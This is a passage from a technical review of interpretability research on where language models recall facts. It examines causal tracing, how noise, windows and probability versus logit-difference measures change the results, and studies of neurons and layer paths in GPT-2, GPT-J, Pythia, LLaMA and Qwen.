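The weak effects at the other relation tokens are more informative, since noise had damaged these tokens too. Perhaps several words together specify the relation, so repairing one helps little. At the last token, MLPs had effects from the early layers up to the middle-to-late ones, whereas attention dominated there when the subject was damaged instead. The network evidently does some work on the relation at the end of the prompt while it is still processing the subject elsewhere.

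Liu and colleagues translated the last token's hidden state after each layer into a ranking of words. They measured what share of the top 50 words belonged to a list of 200 possible answers for the relation, such as languages. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until about layer 36. Removing MLP updates at the last token lowered the share much more than removing attention updates. The correct answer moved up the ranking over the same layers, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J.

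Liu and colleagues conclude that the model extracts the answer from candidates it has built up at the last relation token. But two quantities that both rise through the network will correlate even if neither causes the other. The relation alone can suggest many languages, but it is not enough to determine which one Isabelle Breitman speaks. The simplest way to reconcile their conclusion with the early site is that MLPs at the end of the prompt promote words of the right type, and information from the subject determines which one is chosen. This also fits Arora's corrupted Space Needle run, in which the model no longer identified the building but still predicted cities.

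### Drug groups and their middle tokens

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report an exception to the rule about last tokens. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama-based model for biomedical text. They asked each model which of two compounds, A or B, belongs to a drug group. In one example, the group is "vasoconstrictor agents" and the correct answer is ergotamine. For the corrupted run, they changed the group to "bronchoconstrictor agents", which makes the other option correct. They then restored activations from the original prompt and measured how far the model's preference between A and B recovered.

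Hidden states at the drug group's tokens had an effect only in about the first ten layers, most strongly at tokens in the middle of the group's name. Restoring MLP outputs in windows of about ten layers gave a similar result. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the average maximum effect of the MLP outputs was 0.76 at the drug-group tokens and 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that models may form representations of drug groups by a different mechanism from the one for general facts.

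Their example suggests a simpler explanation. In both prompts, the group's name ends in "agents", so the two runs differ in the tokens before it. Restoring an early hidden state at one of those tokens largely puts the original word back into the prompt, which would help no matter where the model stores its knowledge. At "agents", the two runs differ only in what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. If many of the groups' names end in the same general word, restoring a state at the last token is unlikely to have a strong effect.

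The question also requires a different kind of recall. In a prompt about the Space Needle, the model has to supply the city. Here, both compounds appear after the name of the group, and the model has to choose a letter. It could recall the properties of ergotamine at "ergotamine" and compare them with the requested group at the end of the prompt. The middle tokens of the group's name would then specify which group to look for, but the fact would be recalled at "ergotamine".

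Khwaja and colleagues add that a simple classifier could tell two drug groups apart almost perfectly from the sum of all the activations in a group's name, but did much worse with single tokens. They take this as evidence that the knowledge is distributed over the name. But the classifier using the sum already worked on the starting vectors, before any layer had run. A classifier can distinguish "alpha-agonists" from "alpha-antagonists" by detecting the different words, even if the vectors encode nothing about pharmacology. The study shows that a trace can peak at different tokens depending on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt, but it doesn't establish that pharmacological facts are an exception to the original account.

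### Facts stated in the prompt

In the prompts so far, the model has had to get the answer from its weights. If a user writes "My dog's name is Pepper" and later asks for the name, the answer is already in the text, and attention could copy it from there. An early site at "dog" would then be unnecessary.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026), a study of Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, includes a small test of facts given in this way. The answer depended on the position where the text stated the value, such as "Pepper", and the subject's position held no copy of it. In a left-to-right model, the first mention of the dog can't hold the name, because "Pepper" comes later. The result is therefore informative only for a later mention, such as the one in the question, where the network could have attached the name to the dog but apparently did not.

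The study's main experiment is consistent with this. Jumle recorded how a stated fact changed the late-layer hidden states of the text that followed it, averaged the change, and added the average to the model's states in a new conversation without the statement. At every strength tested, at most 15% of the replies used the fact properly, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the prompt, so a stored average evidently does not replace access to the original words.

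The contrast supports one part of the original account, the idea that the early site has to do with getting information out of the weights. If the site handled any information about a subject, one might expect it to appear for facts from the prompt as well, and it does not. The comparison is loose because the Qwen3.5 models differ from GPT-2 XL in many ways, including their use of a second kind of attention that carries a compressed summary of the text alongside ordinary attention. A better test would trace the same fact in the same model twice, once with the answer in the prompt and once without it.

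### Newly trained facts

A model that can recall a fact from one wording may fail to recall it from another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly in 99.5% of cases, but it never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". They trained another copy on other facts in five different formats before giving it the same training on the new facts. This copy answered the second prompt correctly in 97.7% of cases, although neither stage of its training had included that format.

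The first model had therefore learned the facts but could not retrieve them from the second prompt. To find out where retrieval failed, Jang and colleagues took hidden states from the successful prompt and inserted them into the failing one. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. Replacing the state just before the answer raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, slightly more than the 94.8% achieved by rewriting the prompt to end in "is".

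This result is not good evidence against the early site, because the experiment never damages the country's name, which is the step that makes causal tracing informative about the subject. Both prompts contain the intact name, and up to that point they are almost identical ("The capital of X" and "- Capital of X"). The hidden states at the name may therefore be nearly the same, in which case exchanging them would change nothing, even if the model retrieves the capital at exactly that token. To test for an early site, one would have to damage the country's name in the successful prompt and see which states restore the answer.

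The experiment shows that a usable state at the subject is not enough, because the state at the end of the prompt also has to be right. Jang and colleagues found a single direction, a fixed change to the hidden state, that raised accuracy on the failing prompt from 0% to 92.1% when they added it just before the answer. A direction derived from birth years worked almost as well for capitals, at 91.0%. Since that direction could not have contained the name of any particular capital, it must have helped the model use what it had already learned, much like the states that Wei and colleagues describe as directing later layers to an answer. These results concern facts that a small model learned in brief extra training, and facts it learned from large amounts of varied text may be less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

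## How much does the result depend on the noise, the window and the measure?

A causal trace also depends on choices unrelated to the fact being traced. Researchers have varied the noise, the window and the measure that Meng and colleagues used, and the early site looks weaker under several of the alternatives.

### Different kinds of noise

The original noise had three times the standard deviation of GPT-2 XL's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues also tried noise drawn uniformly from a range of three embedding standard deviations on either side of zero. The traces were usable but the effects were smaller, as one would expect, because this noise has a standard deviation only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings ($3/\sqrt{3}$).

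In another check, Meng and colleagues drew noise from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, so that it varied most in the directions in which tokens differ. The effects were again smaller than with the original noise, but large enough to trace. Noise with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions had been too weak, so the direction of the noise, or its nonzero mean, seems to matter as well as its size. Since the early site also still appeared with noise on the token after the subject, they describe their result as robust to the form of the noise.

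The strength of the noise in GPT-J is less clear. Meng and colleagues report a value of 0.025. Hase and colleagues say they followed Meng and colleagues, but report a standard deviation of 0.094, nearly four times as much. If 0.094 is three standard deviations of GPT-J's embeddings, then 0.025 is less than one standard deviation, which was too weak in GPT-2 XL. If 0.025 is three standard deviations, then Hase and colleagues used more than eleven standard deviations. Neither paper explains the difference. It makes effect sizes for GPT-J hard to compare between the two papers, even as fractions of the total effect, because stronger noise in the rest of the name may interfere more with whatever the experimenter restores.

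In all of these variants, the noised embeddings correspond to no word and did not occur in training. Higher layers may respond to them in ways that reveal little about normal recall.

### Swapping in a real subject

One way to avoid this problem is to replace the subject with another real one. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method with adding noise in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data. Within each pair, the prompts have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is about which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in, and another is about which sports Honus Wagner and Don Shula play. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%, compared with 27.0% in the original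 sample.

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. They found a clear peak around layer 16 (counting from 0) when they corrupted the subject with noise, but when they swapped in a different subject, the peak was "not salient at all" on any measure they used. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. GPT-2 Large showed a similar gap. Effects in the first three layers were large with both methods, but they set these aside because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task.

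Zhang and Nanda suspect that part of the gap comes from the unnatural inputs, and they looked for evidence in a different task. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads at the last token that copy the name they attend to. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before, but now attended mainly to "John", the new correct answer. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads divided their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention brought back the full preference for the correct name after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

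So noise can disrupt the mechanism under study as well as remove information. But in this task the disruption made a restoration look less effective, whereas in factual recall noise made the peak higher. The evidence supports the general worry about noise but doesn't explain the higher peak.

A simpler explanation is that the two methods remove different information. When the Kinkakuji Temple replaces the Eiffel Tower in the prompt, the model still represents a famous landmark in a city. Restoring MLP outputs from the Eiffel Tower run can add only what distinguishes the two landmarks, and intact information about the temple still pushes the model toward Kyoto. In a noised run, the same outputs may also restore general information about the kind of thing the subject is, and no intact information consistently points to another city. On this account, both traces are valid, but the noise peak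 overstates how much of the effect is specific to the Eiffel Tower.

Noise does not always produce a sharper peak than swapping. When Zhang and Nanda traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the effects of single MLPs at the last token were up to four times as concentrated with swapped numbers as with noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping wherever possible, and noise where no similar subject with the same number of tokens exists.

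The result also depends on which words are changed. In the task with John and Mary, replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three known name-copying heads. Replacing the first two names with unrelated ones, or adding noise to them, revealed all three in five of six combinations of method and measure.

Their factual experiments covered only MLP outputs, so the weak peak is mainly evidence against the role of middle-layer MLPs, and weaker evidence about hidden states at the last subject token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba by swapping subjects, hidden states at that token still had strong effects, although Mamba is a different kind of network.

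### Probability or logit difference

A swap also provides a specific wrong answer, such as "Kyoto", which makes another measure possible. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, called a logit. If $z_o$ is the logit of token $o$, then

$$\mathbb{P}[o] = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad \mathrm{LD} = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Kyoto}} = \ln\frac{\mathbb{P}[\text{Paris}]}{\mathbb{P}[\text{Kyoto}]}$$

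where the sum runs over all tokens and LD is the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda report how much of the gap in LD between the clean and corrupted runs a restoration closes.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same restoration. Suppose, for simplicity, that "Paris" and "Kyoto" are the only possible answers, and that the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. These numbers are invented:

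| Restored state | Logit difference | Share of gap closed | Probability of "Paris" | Share of lost probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Middle subject token | −2 | 33% | 11.9% | 12% |
| Last subject token | 2 | 67% | 88.1% | 88% |

The last token has twice the effect of the middle one on the logit difference, but 7.5 times the effect on probability. The same change in logit difference shifts probability much less near 0% than around 50%, so probability makes moderate effects look too small next to strong ones.

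Zhang and Nanda found such a contrast in GPT-2 XL. They added up the effects of MLP outputs over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had more effect in total than the last one. The choice of measure had a similar influence with other window sizes and in GPT-J. This weakens but does not refute the claim that the MLPs contribute to recall specifically at the last subject token. The totals include the first few layers, where restoring an MLP output may do little more than put the original word back, so the last token could still have a peak in the middle layers even with a ratio below 1. In the table, swapping also makes the last token stand out more than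 noise does, even though swapping nearly removes the peak in the middle layers.

The measures can also disagree in the other direction. If "Paris" and "Kyoto" each have a probability of 5% in a corrupted run, and a restoration makes both ten times as likely relative to all other words, the probability of "Paris" rises to 26% but the logit difference stays at zero. Restoring the state evidently makes cities more likely without identifying the right one. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it excludes such general effects.

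However, the result depends on which rival answer is chosen. A state that indicates only that the subject is in Europe would favor "Paris" over "Kyoto" but not over "Rome". Adding noise doesn't produce a natural rival, so Zhang and Nanda used the answer from the paired prompt in their noise experiments too.

Another limitation of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 after a swap, so no restoration could lower it by more than that. As a result, a probability trace missed one of two attention heads known to work against the correct name, while the logit difference revealed both. The same limit applies to the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, where noise left "Seattle" with a probability of 0.001. A state that pulled the model away from "Seattle" would barely show up in that trace.

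Dividing by a small probability can create the opposite problem. An earlier study of arithmetic used a measure that divides the gain in probability by the corrupted probability. Zhang and Nanda repeated the study with swapped numbers and got a very large peak, largely because the divisor was tiny. For example, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.011 is a gain of one percentage point but a relative gain of 1,000%.

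### How a window changes the peak

The steep rise of probability around 50% also affects traces that restore several layers together. Suppose that only the MLPs in layers 16 to 19 contribute to an answer, and that restoring any of them adds 1 to the answer's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, whether or not the others are restored. In the corrupted run, the log-odds are −4. With windows of ten layers that run from $l-4$ to $l+5$, the trace looks like this:

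| Layer $l$ at which the window is plotted | Contributing layers in the window | Probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10, or from 24 | 0 | 1.8% | 0 points |
| 11 or 23 | 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 12 or 22 | 2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 13 or 21 | 3 | 26.9% | 25.1 points |
| 14 to 20 | 4 | 50.0% | 48.2 points |

Restoring each of the four MLPs on its own would gain 2.9 points, or 11.8 points in total (summed before rounding). Restoring all four together gains 48.2 points, about four times as much, even though they contribute independently. The window also spreads the effect of four relevant layers into a smooth hump thirteen layers wide, with a flat top seven layers wide. A single contributing layer would appear as a plateau ten layers wide.

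Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighboring MLP outputs together in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original study, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers had a weak effect, which peaked at layer 15.

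Joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across Zhang and Nanda's combinations of measures, corruption methods and window sizes. The measures include the logit difference, so the shape of the probability curve probably doesn't explain all of the excess. Zhang and Nanda suggest two other causes. Restoring a whole window prevents the MLPs inside it from adding corrupted outputs after the first restored layer. The layers in the window may also carry out some computation together that none of them can do alone.

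The second possibility is close to what Meng and colleagues proposed, so a higher joint effect is not necessarily an error. Zhang and Nanda advise testing single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. Meng and colleagues also gave small single-layer effects as their reason for using windows.

Windows cause a further distortion near the ends of a network. In Hase and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 1, a ten-layer window plotted at layer 5 of GPT-J restores layers 1 to 10, while the window plotted at layer 1 restores only about half as many. Larger windows generally have larger effects, which favors layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. The peak layers for many facts clustered at layers 5 and 24. As Hase and colleagues reduced the window to a single layer, these clusters moved to layers 1 and 28. A peak at layer 5 of GPT-J may therefore reflect where the window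 first reaches its full size. This cannot explain the peak around layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, which is far from both ends.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients could in principle provide an independent check, because the method does not restore activations. The maps that Meng and colleagues made with it were scattered and did not show the early site. They computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to each hidden state, MLP output or attention output at 50 steps, combined the results, and plotted the length of the resulting vector. A length has no sign, so a state that lowers the probability of the correct answer can look as important as one that raises it.

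Some gradient methods do find the early site. The gradient maps of Venhoff and colleagues showed early MLPs at the subject's tokens. Their method estimates the effect of a restoration by comparing clean and corrupted outputs, so it is closer to causal tracing than the method behind Meng and colleagues' maps. Whether a gradient method shows the early site therefore seems to depend on what it compares. This makes the mismatch weak evidence against the early site, and equally weak evidence that causal tracing is the better method.

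### Damaging one component or many

The choice of measure also matters in the opposite test, which damages activations in a clean run. In the example with Paris and Kyoto, suppose that damaging one state lowers the logit difference from 6 to 3. That drop is a quarter of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but the probability of "Paris" falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%. A damage test based on probability can therefore miss a state that matters when the model is confident in its answer. Later layers may also compensate for the damage, making the state's effect even harder to detect. The objection to noise also applies to tests that set an activation to zero.

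Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of components that have a large effect when an experimenter replaces them together. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they gave each component $i$ a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal output with its output $h_i'$ from a corrupted run:

$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h_i'$$

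Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input. All masks start at 0.5. Optimization adjusts them to increase the combined effect, while a penalty pushes them toward 0 or 1 and limits how many stay high. The selected components are those with a mask above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues compared jointly selected sets of components with sets of the components that scored highest when tested alone. They ran both methods on 200 CounterFact prompts in DistilGPT2, a six-layer model, using noise to corrupt the subject. The components were the 4,608 individual entries of the MLP output vectors. The jointly selected sets lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the sets of top individual scorers.

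One test measured gender bias in GPT-2 Medium by replacing a profession such as "nurse" with "man". When entries were chosen by their individual scores, their combined effect stopped growing at about 125, the score for both the top 10% and the top 15%. The joint search found sets with far larger effects, although their exact scores mean little because the measure is a ratio with no upper limit. On the same task in DistilGPT2, individual ranking did slightly better than the joint search for the smallest sets, 14.9 to 11.8.

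Testing components one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other, because damaging only one of them leaves the answer intact. When Yan and colleagues replaced pairs of components in GPT-2 Small, the joint effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

In the gender-bias test with 5% of the entries, the joint search also selected more components from the first layer, while individual ranking favored later layers. Replacing many first-layer outputs comes close to replacing the word itself, so these components need not contain anything the model has learned about nurses. Yan and colleagues do not give the same breakdown by layer for facts, but a joint search on factual prompts could likewise select outputs that carry the subject's name into the network and miss those that recall something about it. Telling the two apart would require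 checking whether damaging the selected components removes one fact about the Space Needle but leaves the model's other knowledge of the building intact.

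## Is a fact recalled in one place or across many layers?

The early site spans multiple layers. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP output at one layer generally had a negligible effect, and Meng and colleagues got their strong effects by restoring windows of ten layers.

Tracing with windows of layers cannot show how each layer contributes. Each layer might supply its own part of the answer, build on what the layers below it have produced, or duplicate what other layers do. To tell these cases apart, researchers had to remove layers, skip them or examine their neurons.

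### Many attributes at one token

If MLPs at "le" recall the properties of the Space Needle, the hidden state there should contain many of them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked for such properties in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They applied the model's final prediction step to hidden states from inside the network, which turns each state into a ranking of tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL (counting from 1), the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

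They then scored each state, much as Choe and colleagues later did, by the share of its top 50 tokens that were on a list of less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this "attributes rate" rose throughout the network to nearly 50%. Random tokens would score about 2%, since a subject's list had an average of 1,154 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

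Geva and colleagues then zeroed the MLP outputs at that token in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. These results support the causal traces' finding that MLPs are important, but give more weight to lower layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that facts are spread across the early MLPs as well as the middle ones.

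The knockout does not fully support that conclusion, for the same reason that knocking out early attention in Qwen did not show where its facts are. If early MLPs only identify Iron Man and later ones supply "Marvel" and "armor", removing the early ones would still empty the list. The attributes rate is also a loose measure, since a word can appear in an article about Iron Man without expressing a fact about the character. Geva and colleagues also point out that the translation into tokens is less accurate in early layers.

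In another knockout, they added no noise and blocked attention from the end of the prompt to every subject token except one. GPT-2 XL's prediction usually survived when the exception was the last subject token, but the answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when it was the first or second-to-last. This suggests that much of the information travels directly from the last subject token to the end of the prompt, which the traces had not established.

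Attention also seems to do more than copy. In 68.2% of prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer at the end of the prompt. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention must have promoted it over hundreds of other candidates. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers earlier versions of the subject's states, this rate fell by up to half, which indicates that processing at the subject's tokens matters for the selection.

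The selection may itself draw on stored associations. For 30.2% of these matches in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. Geva and colleagues infer that attention weights hold facts too. However, some of their examples link types of names to languages or countries, such as "Sven" to Swedish and "stadt" to Germany. These are closer to shortcuts based on the name than to facts about a particular person or town, but they are still a further reason to doubt that recall happens entirely in one place. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) likewise describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms.

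### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

Knocking out ten layers cannot show how MLPs get from a name to a fact. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out at the level of neurons in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They studied one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in one model, Pythia-2.8B. Their sample was 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

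The Google DeepMind researchers first stripped the network down to the parts it needed to recall a person's sport. In this simplified version, attention in layers 0 and 1 (counting from 0) brings the name together at its last token. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then convert the name into a state from which the sport can be read, and later attention, mainly one head in layer 16, carries the result to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 upward with a linear classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. They then also replaced attention outputs from layer 2 upward with their average values. Accuracy was 85% with MLPs only up to layer 6 and reached 94% with more layers, compared with about 33% for guessing.

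The classifier also worked fairly well on names alone, without preceding text about sports. This supports the idea that MLPs look up properties of a subject whether or not the prompt requires them. The division of labor resembles the one the mass-editing paper proposed for GPT-J.

The simplest way for MLPs to perform such a lookup would be in a single step. A neuron could respond only when both parts of a name are present, as in

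$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{Michael}} + x_{\text{Jordan}} - 1)$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the name contains that part and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan, but 0 for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan. If many neurons worked like this in parallel, each MLP could add its share of the facts independently of the other MLPs.

Google DeepMind's tests contradicted this account in three ways:

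- When they replaced the signal from one MLP to another with its average, performance dropped, especially for signals from layer 2. The MLPs therefore do not simply work in parallel.
- They took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and disabled the neurons one at a time. Neurons that recognize his name should have mattered for all nine facts, but the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one moderate correlation was between two years, 1984 for the NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics.
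- They measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its separate parts would predict. For neurons that directly affect the sport, only about 23% of this extra response (the median) arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLPs had begun to combine the names.

The third test relies on a quantity that is zero when a response is just the sum of the responses to the two names. In simplified form, with $a$ for the neuron's activation, it is

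$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael Smith}) - a(\text{Keith Jordan}) + a(\text{Keith Smith})$$

For a neuron that responds only to the full name, this comes to $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The actual calculation averages over many other names.

The researchers then considered a two-stage process. The lower MLPs would scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, and the higher MLPs would use that code to look up facts. This would prevent Michael Jordan's sport from affecting the prediction for every other Michael. The strict version of this account also failed. A classifier should not have been able to identify the sport before the lookup began, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, whereas pure scrambling would produce no such difference.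 Still, most of the MLPs largely broke up the simple sum of the first and last names, so a looser version may be partly right.

The researchers found one neuron with a recognizable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responded more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random player of another sport about 89% of the time. Disabling it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". Most of the computation was spread over many other neurons. They concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

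Their partial result is more informative about layers than about neurons. Recall for these athletes takes several MLPs, some of which depend on the output of earlier ones. The result covers only one relation with three possible answers, so recalling a fact such as the Space Needle's city could take a different number of layers.

### Minimal sets of layers in LLaMA and Qwen

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg study a wider range of facts but treat each layer as a unit. They look for a small set of layers that is enough to process a subject's name. They test LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly with a single-token answer. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

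They first find the point after which the name needs no more processing. An operation called lock takes the hidden states at the subject's tokens after layer $l$ and copies them into every higher layer:

$$h_s^{(k)} := h_s^{(l)} \quad \text{for all } k > l$$

Here $s$ stands for all the subject's tokens. The network processes the other tokens normally, but above layer $l$ the states they can attend to at "Angela Merkel" no longer change. If the experimenter locks these states too early, the model gives a different continuation, such as "The". The necessary processing ends at the lowest layer where the states can be locked and the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in the example.

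A second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point the model needs. It uses states from another run in which Bill Gates replaces Angela Merkel and the answer is "English". To test a path made up of layers 4 and 8, the experimenters set the inputs at the subject's tokens as follows:

| Layer | Input at the subject's tokens |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | States from the Bill Gates run |
| 4 | Original starting vectors for "Angela Merkel" |
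| 5–7 | States from the Bill Gates run |
| 8 | Output of layer 4 |
| 9 and above | Output of the layer below, as usual |

If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. The answer could not have reached later tokens from those layers either, because the states there were about Gates. The experimenters also check that the answer stays the same when they lock the states after layer 9.

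The search builds a path by making the longest successful jump at each step. In the example, feeding Merkel's starting vectors directly into layer 5 produces "English", but feeding them into layer 4 works. The longest successful jump from there is to layer 8. The search ends when it reaches the layer found with lock, or when locking an earlier state on the path already gives the correct answer. It can then run again without the upper limit, which allows it to find paths that end in higher layers. Hochman and colleagues call the two results the primary and the alternative path:

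| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer after which the subject's states suffice | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average steps in the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

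Layer numbering starts at 0, and the starting vectors count as one step. So about 5.6 layers have run in LLaMA (18% of the network) and 9.0 in Qwen (25%) by the time the states suffice. The primary path uses about 4.9 of these layers in LLaMA and 7.0 in Qwen.

These averages support the claim that recall is distributed, since most facts need several layers. The evidence that recall is non-contiguous is stronger for Qwen, where the average path skips 2.0 layers, than for LLaMA, where the average is only 0.7 and two-thirds of paths skip none.

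A state can be sufficient in this sense without containing the word "German". Lock stops further processing only at the subject's tokens, so the states there might identify Merkel, and the model might then compute the language at a later token. Hochman and colleagues tried to recover the subject's full name from states along the path by using another prompt, and succeeded for only 12.9% of primary paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. They conclude that recall does not generally require an explicit representation of the subject's identity. But the states may represent who Merkel is in a form from which this test cannot recover her name.

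The final state of the path is also not always enough on its own. Lock leaves the lower layers intact, so later tokens may already have taken information from them. Hochman and colleagues therefore copied the final state into all higher layers while using Gates's states in the lower ones. The correct answer disappeared for 44.5% of facts in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen. For about 15% of paths, some later token needed correct information from the subject as early as layer 0. These facts do not fit a simple sequence in which the network finishes processing the name before passing on the result.

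The choice of prompts and units also limits what the paths can show. In most of the prompts, the relation comes before the subject, so the states at "Merkel" can already depend on the words "mother tongue". The model might also guess "German" from the name "Angela Merkel", and the experimenters did not filter the sample for such shortcuts. Finally, each step includes both attention and an MLP, and some steps may mainly gather the parts of the name, so the results cannot settle whether Qwen recalls facts in early attention, as Choe and colleagues argue.

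### Alternative paths and self-repair

A layer may be indispensable to the primary path even though the model can produce the same answer by an alternative path. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one, and at least one of these combined paths worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen.

The true number of paths could be higher, because the greedy search always takes the longest jump that works and never goes back to try a shorter one. It can therefore miss other combinations of layers, including shorter paths. The depth of the alternative paths depends on how the experimenters fill the skipped layers. When they used earlier states of the same subject instead of states about Bill Gates, the average last layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Average path length changed little in both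 models.

It is also unclear whether the models use these alternative paths as a backup in normal runs. Higher layers could process a name, but only after the experimenters blocked some layers and fed early states into others. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the paths may be unused remnants of training.

More direct evidence of backup comes from the last token of the prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model on CounterFact prompts. They measured how much each layer's output at the last token directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

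The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers may also depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. If $d_k$ is the direct contribution of layer $k$ and $\delta_l$ is the change in the contribution of a later layer $l$, the total change is approximately

$$\Delta = -d_k + \sum_{l>k}\delta_l$$

Suppose a layer contributes 3 to the answer's logit. After it is removed, a later attention layer contributes 1.5 more and later MLPs subtract 0.5 less, so the logit falls by only 1 instead of 3. These numbers are invented, but the examples that McGrath and colleagues give follow this pattern. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and later MLPs reduced the answer's logit less.

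This self-repair is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. It occurred in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain it.

Because of self-repair, a component can matter even when knocking it out has little effect. But McGrath and colleagues tested outputs at the last token of the prompt, so their results do not show that layers at "le" compensate for each other in the same way. The alternative paths make such compensation plausible. A direct test would remove a layer from the primary path at the subject's tokens and check whether higher layers there change their contributions without being rerouted.

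### Are the middle layers interchangeable?

The alternative paths give some support to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, since these paths show that higher layers can often do work that lower layers normally do. The combined paths show that parts of different sequences can sometimes fit together.

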